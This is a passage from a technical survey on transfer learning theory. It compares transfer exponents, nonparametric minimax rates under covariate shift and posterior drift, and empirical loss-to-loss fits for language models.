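Hanneke and Kpotufe write that convex settings always fall in the weak regime, where optimal rates are no better than those of a method that ignores one dataset. Their theorem is about the moduli, which describe each model only by its source risk and target risk, so it does not rule out a faster rate when more is known about the errors. Their claim contradicts the regression result only if it is read as covering all minimax rates.

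The smaller regression example shows how much those two numbers leave out. With source data alone, source risk is lowest, at about 0.004, when about 27 features are estimated. Every model here has a target risk no higher than its source risk, and a model that is wrong only on the first feature has equal risks, so δ(ε) = ε. The modulus therefore bounds the target risk by about 0.004. The fitted model's target risk is only about 0.00016, because its errors are spread over all 27 features and the target rarely contains the later ones. The bound is loose because the modulus also covers models with all their error on the first feature, which the training method does not produce.

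Combining source and target data can improve the rate when the number of directions grows with the sample. In d dimensions, let r_j be the source mean square divided by the target mean square in direction j. The combined error is of order Σ 1/(n + N·r_j), which is at least 1/(2d) times the smaller of the two separate errors. For a fixed d, combining the data can improve only the constant, as in the example with two coefficients. In the ridge problem, the number of features worth estimating grows with the sample, so the gain can also grow and change the rate.

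The two lower bounds also cover different classes of problems. The bound from Hanneke and Kpotufe limits only the floor and Λ, the largest ratio of target to source mean squares, so it covers pairs in which every direction is as unfavourable as the worst. Wu and colleagues fix the mean square of every feature. The results are therefore compatible, and a convex loss alone does not rule out a gain from combining datasets.

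### Measuring speed to learn position

The same sum appears in a problem with no mismatch between source and target inputs. *Synergistic Learning in Domain Adaptation with a Known Link* (Xiang, Zhou and Yang, 2026) studies cases where a known operation turns the source function into the target function. For example, the source data could be noisy measurements of a vehicle's speed and the target data noisy measurements of its position, which is the integral of speed.

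Suppose the method uses position data to fix the vehicle's location at K checkpoints and speed data to fill in the path between them. Each checkpoint has a squared error of about K/n, since it can use about n/K position measurements. Integrating the speed between neighbouring checkpoints adds about 1/(N·K). The two are equal at K = √(n/N), which gives an error of about

1/√(n·N).

Xiang and colleagues prove that this is the joint minimax rate when n grows faster than N, but not too much faster. For a speed function with smoothness 1, 10,000 speed measurements alone give an error of about 0.0001, and so do 100,000 position measurements alone. The two sets together give an error of about 0.00003. The rates are the same as in the ridge example because, for the component of the path with frequency j, a speed measurement carries about j² times as much information as a position measurement.

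If the target is speed and the source is position, the factor becomes j^(-2), and the gain disappears when both input densities are bounded above and away from zero. Such densities also give no gain in the rate under ordinary covariate shift. *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation* (2025) found that a gain is possible if source inputs become rare enough near some point.

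### How much weight should the source get?

In practice, developers often train on a weighted mixture, and the weight itself changes the link between training risk and target risk. Chen and Feng calculate this link exactly for binary classification with hinge loss. Let the source have total weight u and the target 1 − u. At each input, define a domain's vote as the input's density times the difference between the probabilities of a positive and a negative label. The mixture's vote is then

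(1 − u) × target vote + u × source vote.

In one of their examples, the target vote is 0.2 and the source vote is −0.3. The mixture's vote is 0.2 − 0.5u, so once u exceeds 0.4, the best label under the mixture is the wrong one for the target. Even when u is below 0.4, a mistake adds less excess risk on the mixture than on the target. At u = 0.2, the mixture's vote is 0.1, so each unit of excess risk on the mixture allows two units on the target.

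The predictor with the largest target excess risk at a given mixture excess risk t first makes every mistake that adds nothing to the mixture excess risk. It then makes the mistakes with the highest ratio of added target excess risk to added mixture excess risk, until its mixture excess risk reaches t. As a function of t, the largest target excess risk is a concave curve that starts at a floor and eventually levels off. The curve is exact because some predictor attains it at each t. It plays the same role as the weak modulus, but it changes with u because it compares the target with the training mixture.

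Suppose three groups of inputs have target votes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. One source has votes of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which match the target's in sign. Another has votes of 0.5, −0.2 and −0.3. With 100 target and 10,000 source examples, Chen and Feng's effective sample size is the smaller of 100/(1 − u) and 10,000/u. If mixture excess risk is 1 divided by this size, the bounds on target excess risk are as follows.

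| Source weight u | Mixture excess risk | Target bound, agreeing source | Target bound, opposing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.60 |

With the opposing source, a larger weight makes the mixture easier to learn but worsens the target bound. At u = 0.2 the right label is still the more likely one in every group of the mixture, but the bound is four times the one for target data alone. Where the votes have opposite signs, a wrong label adds more than 1/(1 − u) times as much excess error on the target as on the mixture, while the effective sample size is at most n/(1 − u). When the rate is one over the sample size, converting the mixture bound to a target bound therefore loses more than the larger sample gains. Using such a source can improve the guarantee only if its confident labels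 elsewhere make the mixture easier to learn by more than the sample size suggests.

These curves assume that both distributions are known. For unknown distributions, Chen and Feng's minimax rate on problems with tilted boundaries, given earlier in another form, is

[n + s²/(1/N + τ²)]^(-1),

with s again for the strength of the source signal and τ for the largest tilt. More source data reduce the sampling error 1/N but not τ². The two are equal at N = 1/τ², where the source provides half the value it can ever provide.

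For example, let n = 50, s = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. Leaving out constants, the error is 0.02 with no source data and 0.016 with 100 source examples, which are equivalent to 12.5 target examples. With 10,000 source examples the error is 0.0134, and with unlimited source data it is 0.0133, the same as with 25 more target labels. Because the formula adds the target sample size to the source's effective sample size, using both datasets in this class at most halves the error from using the better one alone.

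## How do exponents work when no fixed model class is assumed?

Most of the links so far compare models in a fixed class of finite VC dimension. Nonparametric methods, such as nearest neighbours, have no such class. They can fit almost any shape given enough data, so theorists measure their excess risk against the best predictor of any kind.

If H contains every classifier, the transfer exponent is much less useful. The VC dimension is then infinite, so there is no source rate to convert into a target rate. A low source error may also fail to guarantee a low target error for reasons that don't matter in practice. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly over a square, target inputs lie on a line through it, and labels have no noise. The line has source probability zero, so a classifier that is wrong everywhere on the line and right elsewhere has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1.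 But if the labelling rule varies smoothly across the square, source examples near the line help predict the labels on it.

Nonparametric theory therefore assumes smoothness instead of a model class. Let η(x) again be the probability that input x has a positive label. The usual assumption is that η changes by at most a constant times r^s between inputs a distance r apart, for some s between 0 and 1. Source data can then help at a target input if enough source examples are nearby.

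### Source mass in small balls

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure how thin the source can be around target inputs. They assume covariate shift, so η is the same for source and target. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around x, with distances scaled so that the whole input space has diameter 1. The condition is

P_X(B(x, r)) ≥ C · Q_X(B(x, r)) · r^κ

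for some constant C > 0, every radius r up to 1 and almost every target input x. They call κ a transfer exponent too, but it compares inputs and not risks. The easiest case is κ = 0.

| Source and target inputs | κ |
|---|---|
| Density ratio of target to source is bounded | 0 |
| Target uniform, source density falls to zero as distance^c at one point | c |
| Target fills d_Q dimensions inside a source of d_P dimensions | d_P − d_Q |
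| Some target inputs lie outside the source's range | ∞ |

For the line in the square, κ = 1. In the other direction κ is infinite, because most of the square is away from the line.

A single exponent works less well when the target lies near a surface but not exactly on it. If the target fills a strip of width w around the line, we can take κ = 0 with a constant of order w, or κ = 1 with a constant of order 1. Neither choice accurately describes both balls smaller than w and larger ones. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (2025) studies such targets and cautions that using earlier transfer exponents directly can miss the minimax rate.

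### From balls to a rate

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the majority label among the k training examples closest to x. Its estimate of η(x) has a sampling error of about 1/√k and a bias of at most order r^s, where r is the distance to the farthest of the k neighbours.

If target inputs fill d dimensions evenly, a ball of radius r contains about n·r^d target examples and at least about N·r^(d+κ) source examples. Source data therefore behave like target data in d + κ dimensions. With source data alone, balancing 1/√k against r^s gives

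error in η ≈ N^(−s/(2s+d+κ)).

An error of size t in η can change the predicted label only where η is within t of 1/2. Suppose the share of target inputs this close to 1/2 is at most of order t^m. This margin exponent m is another way to write the noise exponent, with β_Q = m/(1+m). Each wrong label costs at most 2t, so the excess risk is of order t^(1+m). With both samples, the rate is

E_Q ≈ (N^((2s+d)/(2s+d+κ)) + n)^(−s(1+m)/(2s+d)).

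Kpotufe and Martinet prove that no method can guarantee a better rate over this class of problems, provided s·m ≤ d. The lower bound holds even for a method that knows both input distributions, so unlabelled data cannot improve the rate. If target inputs don't have to fill their region evenly, the rate has the same form with 2s + d replaced by 2s + d + s·m.

For example, let s = 1, m = 1 and d = 2, and let the source fill four dimensions, so κ = 2. A million source examples are then worth 1,000,000^(4/6), or 10,000, target examples, and either sample gives an error of about 0.01, ignoring constants. With κ = 0, a million source examples would give an error of 0.001. If the target fills ten dimensions and κ is still 2, a million source examples are worth about 139,000 target examples, but the error is 0.14. The source's two extra dimensions matter less in this case because learning in ten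 dimensions is already slow.

Kpotufe and Martinet also give a method that reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, without being given κ, s or m. It chooses the number of neighbours separately at each input and queries a target label only where too few of the nearby examples already have labels. When N^(d/(d+κ)) is well above n, it very probably queries none. In the example with κ = 2, that threshold is about 1,000 target inputs, although target labels start to improve the rate only at about 10,000. Between the two, the method may query labels that improve the error by at most a constant factor. Kpotufe and Martinet leave open whether a method that isn't given the exponents can avoid this.

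### When the label probabilities differ

Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study the opposite case, posterior drift, where the inputs are nearly the same but the label probabilities differ. One of their examples is crowdsourcing, with many labels from the public and a few from experts. They require the more likely label at each input to be the same in both domains, and

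|η_P(x) − 1/2| ≥ C · |η_Q(x) − 1/2|^θ.

The number θ is the relative signal exponent. If θ = 2 and C = 1, an input with η_Q = 0.6 may have η_P as low as 0.51.

Consider an input where η_Q differs from 1/2 by t. By smoothness, η_Q stays on the same side of 1/2 in a ball of radius about t^(1/s), which contains about N·t^(d/s) source examples. The source signal there is at least of order t^θ, so finding the right label takes about 1/t^(2θ) examples. Setting the two equal gives the smallest t that source data can resolve, N^(−s/(2θs+d)). The joint minimax rate is

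E_Q ≈ (N^((2s+d)/(2θs+d)) + n)^(−s(1+m)/(2s+d)).

With s = 1 and d = 2, a million source examples are worth 10,000 target examples at θ = 2, the same as at κ = 2 under covariate shift. At θ = 1/2, they are worth 100 million target examples, because near the boundary source labels are much clearer than target labels.

Cai and Wei's adaptive classifier starts with the nearest example from either sample and adds one neighbour at a time. After each step it computes how strongly each sample's labels favour one class, relative to chance. If both samples favour the same class, it combines their evidence; otherwise it uses the stronger evidence. It stops once the evidence passes a threshold. The classifier reaches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor and does not need θ, s or m as inputs.

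This argument uses only the smoothness of η_Q. *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model* (Liu, Li and Shang, 2020) assumes that η_P is also smooth, and finds that the form of the minimax rate depends on how the two smoothness levels compare.

### Different cut-offs and a few poorly covered inputs

*Adaptive transfer learning* (Reeve, Cannings and Samworth, 2021) relaxes both assumptions. The best label for an input can differ between source and target. For example, suppose the target label is whether a person is at risk of breast cancer, but the source records a positive label only if the person was also tested. If 30% of people at risk were tested, regardless of their other features, then η_P = 0.3·η_Q, so the right cut-off on the source is 0.15 instead of 0.5. More generally, a decision tree divides the inputs into L cells, and within each cell η_P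 is an increasing function of η_Q, up to an error of at most Δ.

Let φ be the smallest slope of these functions, measured from the point where η_Q = 1/2. The source sample then counts as φ²N examples, so a million source examples count as 90,000 when φ = 0.3. Finding the L cut-offs requires target labels and adds an error of order (L/n)^((1+m)/(2+m)), which is 0.01 for one cell, m = 1 and 1,000 labels. The mismatch Δ adds an error floor of order (Δ/φ)^(1+m). If these errors are too large, a method can ignore the source and get the rate for target data alone.

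For the inputs, Reeve and colleagues replace the ball-mass condition with one that allows a few poorly covered target inputs. They define the lower density of the source at x as the smallest value of P_X(B(x, r))/r^(d_P) over radii r below 1, for a chosen dimension d_P. The share of target inputs where it is below ξ must be at most of order ξ^a, for some tail exponent a > 0. A larger a means better coverage. The source part of the rate is

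N^(−s·a·(1+m)/(a(2s+d_P)+s·m)),

leaving out logarithms. A ball-mass exponent κ implies the new condition, with d_P raised by κ and with the tail exponent that the target has for its own inputs.

The new condition can give faster rates than the ball-mass condition. Suppose target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the source density is 2x. The ball-mass exponent is 1 because the source density falls to zero at x = 0. With s = 1/2 and m = 1, this gives a rate of N^(-1/3). The lower density at x is of order x, so it is below ξ only for a share of order ξ of target inputs. This allows d_P = 1 and a = 1, which improves the rate to N^(-2/5). For a million source examples, the two rates are 0.01 and about 0.004. They differ because the ball-mass condition allows every target input to be as poorly covered as those at 0, while the tail exponent reflects how few such inputs there are.

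The difference is larger for normal distributions. Kpotufe and Martinet give two well-separated normal distributions as a case where κ is infinite, and suggest that transfer might be hard for any method. But Reeve and colleagues show that any a below 1 works if source and target are normal with the same variance and different means. With s = m = 1 and one input dimension, the exponent in the rate can then be arbitrarily close to 1/2, and the distance between the means affects only the constant. If the source has half the target's variance, a = 1/2 and the rate is N^(-2/5).

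### Unbounded inputs

When inputs are unbounded, the ratio of source mass to target mass in a ball can shrink to zero as the ball moves outward, so no finite κ exists. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, from March 2026, covers many such cases for squared loss. At an input with source density p(x), a well-chosen number of neighbours gives a squared error of about (N·p(x))^(−r), where r = 2s/(2s+d). Averaged over the target inputs, this is

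N^(−r) · (target average of p(X)^(−r)).

If the average is finite, the rate is N^(−r), the same as without a shift. Otherwise the rate drops to N^(−u), where u is the source's integrability index, the largest power (or the limit of such powers) for which the target average of p(X)^(−u) is finite. The target has its own index v, defined the same way but with the target density, so a heavy tail can slow learning even without a shift. For example, with one input and s = 1, r is 2/3, but if the target density falls as x^(−2), v is only 1/2 and the rate is n^(−1/2).

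If u and v are both above r or both below it, the joint minimax rate is the better of the two separate rates. If one is above and one below, there is a range of sample sizes where using both samples is faster. For example, let the target density be e^(−x) and the source density 3e^(−3x), so that u = 1/3 and v = 1. With s = 1, the separate rates are N^(-1/3) and n^(-2/3). When n is between N^(1/3) and N, the joint rate is

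N^(-1/6) · n^(-1/2).

Either a million source examples or 1,000 target examples give an error of about 0.01, and the two samples together give 0.003. The source sample is denser for inputs below about 4 and the target sample is denser above that, so each adds data where the other is sparse. The method that achieves these rates, up to logarithmic factors, estimates both densities from the data. It requires r as an input, but not u or v.

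The theory requires the probability mass of every small ball to be within a constant factor of the ball's volume times the density at its centre. Exponential distributions and power-law tails satisfy this condition, but normal distributions do not, nor do densities that fall to zero at a point as a power of distance.

Viel (2026), in *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer*, uses a related condition that also covers normal distributions, but for the easier task of estimating a single average over the target, such as the target risk of an existing model. The method gives each unlabelled target input the label of its nearest source example and averages the results. Its mean squared error is of order 1/N + 1/n when d ≤ 2s, where n is the number of unlabelled target inputs. For exponential distributions, the condition requires the average target input to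 be less than twice the average source input, which rules out the pair above.

### Thin sources and synergy

In *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, from November 2025, Zhou and Yang calculate the joint rate for a case that the March 2026 theory excludes. Target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the source density is c·x^(c−1), so source inputs are rare near 0 when c is large. Combining the samples improves the rate only if c > 2 + 1/(2s) and n lies strictly between N^((2s+1)/(2s+c)) and N in order of magnitude. The rate is then

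(n/N)^(1/(c−1)) · n^(−2s/(2s+1)).

The first factor is, up to a constant, the share of target inputs close enough to 0 that the target sample is denser than the source sample. The second is the squared error in that region. Farther from 0, the source sample is denser and the error falls quickly.

With c = 4 and s = 1, either 10,000 source examples or 1,000 target examples alone give an error of about 0.01. Together they give an error of 0.0046. With 100 million source examples and a million target examples, the combined error is 4.6 times lower than the error from either set alone.

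For this source, κ = 3 and u = 1/3. Either value would imply a rate of N^(-1/3) for source data alone, but the true rate is N^(-1/2). The ball-mass exponent is calculated as if every target input were at 0, while the integrability index uses only the density at each input and leaves out source examples a little farther away.

Zhou and Yang's simulations agree with the theory, but the effect is small at ordinary sample sizes. They set c = 4, tested s = 0.5 and s = 0.9, and used between 3,000 and 100,000 source examples. Over that range, the theory predicts that the advantage from combining grows by only about 15% to 25%.

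### When one kind of exponent implies another

| Exponent | What it describes | No loss from using source data | Harder transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer exponent ρ | Risks of models | 1 | Larger |
| Ball-mass exponent κ | Input mass near target inputs | 0 | Larger |
| Relative signal exponent θ | Strength of the label signal | 1 | Larger |
| Tail exponent a | Share of poorly covered target inputs | The target's own value | Smaller |
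| Integrability index u | Source density at target inputs | r or more | Smaller |

The other exponents describe the data and give a rate only for methods that exploit smoothness. Hanneke and Kpotufe's transfer exponent, in contrast, covers every model in the class. In the square example, κ is 1, but a classifier with zero source error can still be wrong on the whole line.

A good link between risks does not imply good coverage. In the earlier example with two spheres, ρ is 1, but κ is infinite because the inputs never overlap.

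Good coverage bounds the marginal transfer exponent when models can differ only on regions that contain large enough balls. For thresholds and a uniform target, the inputs on which a model disagrees with the true rule form an interval. An interval of length ℓ is a ball of radius ℓ/2, so its source mass is at least of order ℓ^(1+κ). The marginal transfer exponent is therefore at most 1 + κ. The source density 2x attains this bound, with κ = 1 and a marginal exponent of 2.

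The relative signal exponent θ implies a link for every classifier. When source and target have the same input distribution and θ is at least 1, averaging Cai and Wei's inequality over the inputs where a classifier is wrong gives ρ ≤ θ. When θ is below 1, it gives only ρ = 1, because a classifier can be wrong solely on inputs with clear labels, where source and target excess risk are of the same order. A link over all classifiers therefore does not capture the advantage that made a million source examples as useful as 100 million target examples.

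For regression under covariate shift, with squared loss and functions of smoothness s, coverage gives ρ ≤ 1 + κ/(2s). If the typical error on the target is e, smoothness keeps the error of order e within a distance of about e^(1/s) of a typical target point. The source mass in that region is at least of order e^(κ/s) times the target mass. The source excess risk is therefore at least of order e^(2+κ/s), which is the target excess risk, e², raised to the power 1 + κ/(2s).

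Converting risks through this link can still give a much slower rate than a direct argument. With s = 1, a two-dimensional target and an evenly spread four-dimensional source, the source rate is N^(-1/3) and ρ = 2, so the converted rate is N^(-1/6). The direct nearest-neighbour argument gives N^(-1/3) on the target. For a million source examples, the converted rate is 0.1 and the direct rate is 0.01. The gap arises because the link must also hold for functions whose errors are all near the target surface, whereas nearest-neighbour errors are of similar size throughout the source.

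## Can the link be measured in trained models?

One objection to this theory is that its theorems assume a link between source and target risk that researchers seldom test. For example, Deng and colleagues prove that the link holds with a power of 1/2 for two pretraining methods, but they do not measure that power in a trained network.

A direct test would need many models with a wide range of source excess risks, and the target excess risk of each one. The power would be the slope of target excess risk against source excess risk on logarithmic axes. But experiments measure risk, not excess risk. Researchers would have to subtract the lowest achievable source loss from the source risk, and subtract from the target risk the loss that remains when source excess risk reaches zero, but nobody knows either number for natural text or images.

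Small mistakes in these numbers change the slope a lot. Suppose the lowest achievable source loss is 2.00, three models have source losses of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.1, and target excess risk equals source excess risk, so the true power is 1. A researcher who estimates the lowest source loss as 1.90 would calculate source excess risks of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a power of about 1.5. An estimate of 2.05 would give a power of about 0.7.

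### Predicting one loss from another

The closest measurements come from language models. Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, trained 528 models with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, 88 on each of six datasets. They fitted curves of the form

target loss ≈ K·(source loss − E)^κ + F.

Here κ is a power, unrelated to the ball-mass exponent. E is the lowest achievable source loss, and F is the target loss of a model that achieves it. The floor, as used so far, is F minus the lowest achievable target loss.

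To estimate E and F, they fitted scaling laws, which predict loss from model size and amount of training data, and took the predicted losses for unlimited size and data. They then fitted K and κ. As a test, they trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on each dataset, using about 20 times the largest amount of compute in the fits. The curves generally predicted these models' losses well, but they were less reliable on downstream tasks.

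Brandfonbrener and colleagues used this formula for three kinds of comparison, and only one of them relates a model's source loss to the same model's target loss, as a transferability assumption does. The second compares two models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of data from different datasets, with each model tested on its own dataset. In this comparison, κ ranges from 0.88 to 1.13. Both extremes come from pairing StarCoder, which is all code, with SlimPajama, a general text mixture, because swapping the two datasets turns κ into roughly its reciprocal. These values show that loss falls at similar rates on different datasets. They don't measure transfer, because two languages with nothing in common could give κ = 1 even if a model trained on one were useless on the other. The third comparison pairs models in the same way but tests both on the same downstream task, to predict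 how a change of training data would affect performance on that task.

The relevant comparison is between a single model's loss on its training distribution and its loss on other data. When the other data are another pretraining dataset, κ is often close to 1. An exception is transfer from ordinary English text to code, where κ is above 1 and further reductions in the loss on English eventually do little to reduce the loss on code. The curves bend more on downstream tasks, where κ is often below 1. The table gives three fits for models trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. The target loss is the log loss on the correct answer to a multiple-choice question, without fine-tuning.

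| Target task | κ | K | F | Cut in source excess loss needed for a tenfold cut in target loss above F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 1.08 | 0.93 | 2.12 | 8 times |
| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 0.53 | 2.35 | 1.41 | 77 times |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.36 | 4.68 | 0.07 | 600 times |

### Rising returns and slow rates

Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe κ below 1 as increasing returns to improvements in training loss, whereas in the theory so far, a power below 1 has meant slow transfer. Both descriptions are right because they are based on different measures of progress.

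On ARC-Easy, cutting source excess loss from 1 to 0.5 lowers the target loss by about 1.03, or 2.1 per unit of source loss. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the target loss by a further 0.81, or 3.2 per unit. The same reduction in source loss therefore lowers the target loss more as training improves. But each halving of source excess loss removes only 22% of the target loss above F, compared with half if κ were 1.

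The second measure determines the learning rate. The fitted scaling law for FineWeb-Edu implies that source excess loss falls roughly as compute to the power −0.22, so halving it takes about 24 times as much compute. If the ARC-Easy curve continued to hold, halving the amount by which target loss exceeds F would take about 7,000 times as much.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that κ falls below 1 when the target task resembles a rare part of the pretraining data, which only larger models or longer training can fit. A change of loss, which gives a similar power of 1/2, does not explain the value of 0.53 for MMLU-STEM, because source and target both use log loss.

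### How much the fits can establish

The fits cover a narrow range of source excess loss. According to the scaling law for FineWeb-Edu, the best models have a source excess loss of about 1.6 at the smallest computing budget and 0.48 at the largest. The 3.3-billion-parameter model reaches about 0.25. A transfer exponent describes what happens as source excess risk goes to zero, and these losses are still far from zero.

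Over such a range, very different curves look alike. For ARC-Easy, a curve with F = 2 and κ = 0.64 stays within 0.1 of the published one for source excess losses between 0.48 and 1.6. At a source excess loss of 0.25, the two differ by 0.18, or about 6%. That would be hard to detect, since the best method Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried for predicting a large model's ARC-Easy loss on a new dataset was off by 10% on average. They say the lowest achievable losses are fundamentally difficult to estimate and suspect that poor estimates explain many of the failed fits.

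Poor tuning can add to the error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. They saw no scaling law with 4 training configurations per model size and needed 256 to fit an accurate one. Larger models were less sensitive to tuning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues used one learning rate and one batch size throughout, which could distort the losses of their smallest models and therefore the estimates of E and F.

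The floors are still informative when they differ by a lot. For models trained on StarCoder, the estimated F on HellaSwag is 2.48, compared with 2.08 for models trained on SlimPajama. If both estimates are right, a model trained only on StarCoder has a floor of at least 0.40 on HellaSwag, no matter how large it is or how long it trains.

Accuracy is harder to fit than loss. Weak models score at chance on a multiple-choice test, so their error rate levels off, whereas a power law would grow without limit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues added an extra parameter to handle this but were still not confident in the curves. The fits therefore give only limited evidence about the theory for classification, where target risk is usually an error rate. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data on how task performance changes with pretraining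 loss. They found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the setup could completely change the trend.

### Why a fitted power is not a transfer exponent

Even a perfect fit would not give the transfer exponent, because the curve is fitted only to models that training produced, and the exponent has to hold for every model in the class, including those that no training run would produce.

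The earlier threshold example, where source inputs are rare just above the true cut-off of 0, shows the difference. A cut-off slightly above 0 has a target error of √(E_P/2), while one below 0 has equal source and target errors. If the training method always returns the lowest cut-off that fits the sample, every trained model lies below 0 and the fitted power is exactly 1. If it always returns the highest, the fitted power is 1/2. Neither method makes mistakes on the source sample, and the transfer exponent of the class is 2 for both.

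Measurements can still show that a link is worse than assumed. Every trained model belongs to the class, so the weak modulus is at least as high as the trained models' curve. If the ARC-Easy curve held down to zero source excess loss, and the floor were no higher than the fitted one, then ρ would be at least 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Testing trained models cannot establish an upper limit on ρ, because some untested model might do worse.

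These fits also provide little evidence about representation transferability, which allows a new head for the target task, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested their models unchanged. A model may have a high loss on multiple-choice questions only because its output layer is unsuited to the format, and a new head could fix that.

### What moves the curves

If a fitted curve depends on which models training produces, changing the training method could change the curve. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how much it changes in *LLMs on the Line*, using over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They trained Llama models, which are transformers, and Mamba models, which use a different architecture called a state-space model, and added published models. They changed one factor at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old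 curve.

| What they changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Large |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into units | Minor |
| Architecture | Slight |
| Model size, context length, learning rate, schedule, weight decay | Negligible |

The choice of training data can matter enough that models with lower validation loss have higher loss on downstream tasks. Among models with about 420 million parameters, those trained on a version of The Pile, a varied text collection, had an average loss of 3.41 across five validation sets, compared with about 3.6 for those trained on FineWeb-Edu. On the downstream tasks, The Pile models had an average loss of about 4.7, and the FineWeb-Edu models about 4.0.

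Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that two models with similar losses on the same pretraining data will have similar losses downstream. This holds better on average across tasks than for individual tasks. After 8 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a Llama and a Mamba model both had a loss of 2.90 on that dataset. Their HellaSwag losses were almost identical, at 3.02 and 3.01, but their ARC-Easy losses were 5.73 and 5.27. When both trained on C4, another web collection, Llama had the lower ARC-Easy loss, so Mamba's advantage on that task is not consistent.

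However, some published models deviated from the curves, possibly because they use the same weights for reading and predicting tokens. Most of the checkpoints also come from the middle of a run, before the learning rate has finished decaying. In the 2026 experiments with small models, decaying the learning rate reduced the squared error of scaling-law predictions by 98%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues use their scaling laws only to estimate E and F, so the unfinished decay would affect the fitted powers more than the finding that data matter most.

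The 2026 paper calls the pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of log loss) and assumes that it holds when the pretraining data are fixed. Other recent experiments have found cases where the correspondence fails.

### Equal pretraining loss, unequal transfer

The clearest of these cases comes from artificial text, where the lowest achievable loss is known. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated sentences from a random grammar and trained transformers to fill in masked words. They then froze each network and fitted a linear head to predict parts of a sentence's grammatical structure. They calculated from the grammar that the lowest achievable pretraining loss was 3.196.

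| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Adversarial training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial version added an objective designed to damage downstream performance without changing the pretraining loss. The lookup table is a hypothetical network whose features are the exact probabilities of each possible masked word. Liu and colleagues did not train it, but they computed its features and fit a head to them. It achieves the best possible pretraining loss but has the lowest downstream accuracy of the three.

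On task A, the lookup table's error rate is 18.7 percentage points higher than the standard network's. The lookup table's pretraining excess loss is zero, so no exponent can account for the gap. A bound that covers this representation needs a floor of about 0.19, apart from any error in fitting the heads. The floor in Deng and colleagues' theorem depends on "the best pretraining representation", so its value is ambiguous when several representations tie for the lowest pretraining loss.

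The same table shows that ordinary training can be far from the worst case, since the standard network transfers much better than the pretraining loss alone guarantees. Making a trained network transfer badly took deliberate effort. Liu and colleagues also found that larger models transferred better at nearly the same pretraining loss, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on three kinds of artificial text. Accuracy kept rising with further training even after the pretraining loss stopped falling.

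They attribute these differences to flatness, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They prove that, among solutions with the lowest pretraining loss, stochastic gradient descent drifts toward flatter ones. In their experiments, flatter models also transferred better. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping the learning rate constant preserves flatness and makes models easier to adapt. However, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that among fine-tuned models with the same validation loss, flatness did not reliably predict which would do better on customers' tasks. This result concerns flatness after fine-tuning, so it does not directly contradict the result for pretraining, but it makes flatness doubtful as a general explanation.

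### Does this happen with ordinary text?

Liu and colleagues' networks were within about 0.01 of the lowest achievable loss, where differences in loss no longer separate good representations from bad ones. Language models trained on ordinary text are much farther from their lowest achievable loss, but similar gaps appear in them too.

*Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimiser so that updates that help one source of training text also tend to help the others. A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way had a pretraining loss of 1.602, compared with 1.606 for the standard optimiser. Accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 37.1% to 40.3% on average over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell by about 3 points.

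The 0.004 difference in pretraining loss is too small to explain the average gain of 3.2 points. A different optimiser, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. At that rate, a difference of 0.004 would account for about 0.3 points. With 1 billion parameters, the pretraining losses were equal to three decimal places, and average accuracy still rose by 1.7 points.

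A model with a worse pretraining loss can perform better after fine-tuning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step, and then fine-tuned each model on reasoning tasks. For a 1-billion-parameter model with a long pretraining run, the usual setting of 0.1 gave a pretraining loss of 2.609. Settings of 0.3 and 1.0 gave higher losses of 2.621 and 2.706, but those models did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

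This does not necessarily conflict with *LLMs on the Line*, where weight decay made no difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only weight decay values of 0.033 and 0.1, and they tested models without fine-tuning. Han and colleagues tested values up to ten times higher and measured how well the models adapted. They also found that lower pretraining loss usually went with better results after fine-tuning, but they call these correlations only suggestive because each group had at most ten models. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) examines cases in chemistry where pretraining loss fails to predict downstream results.

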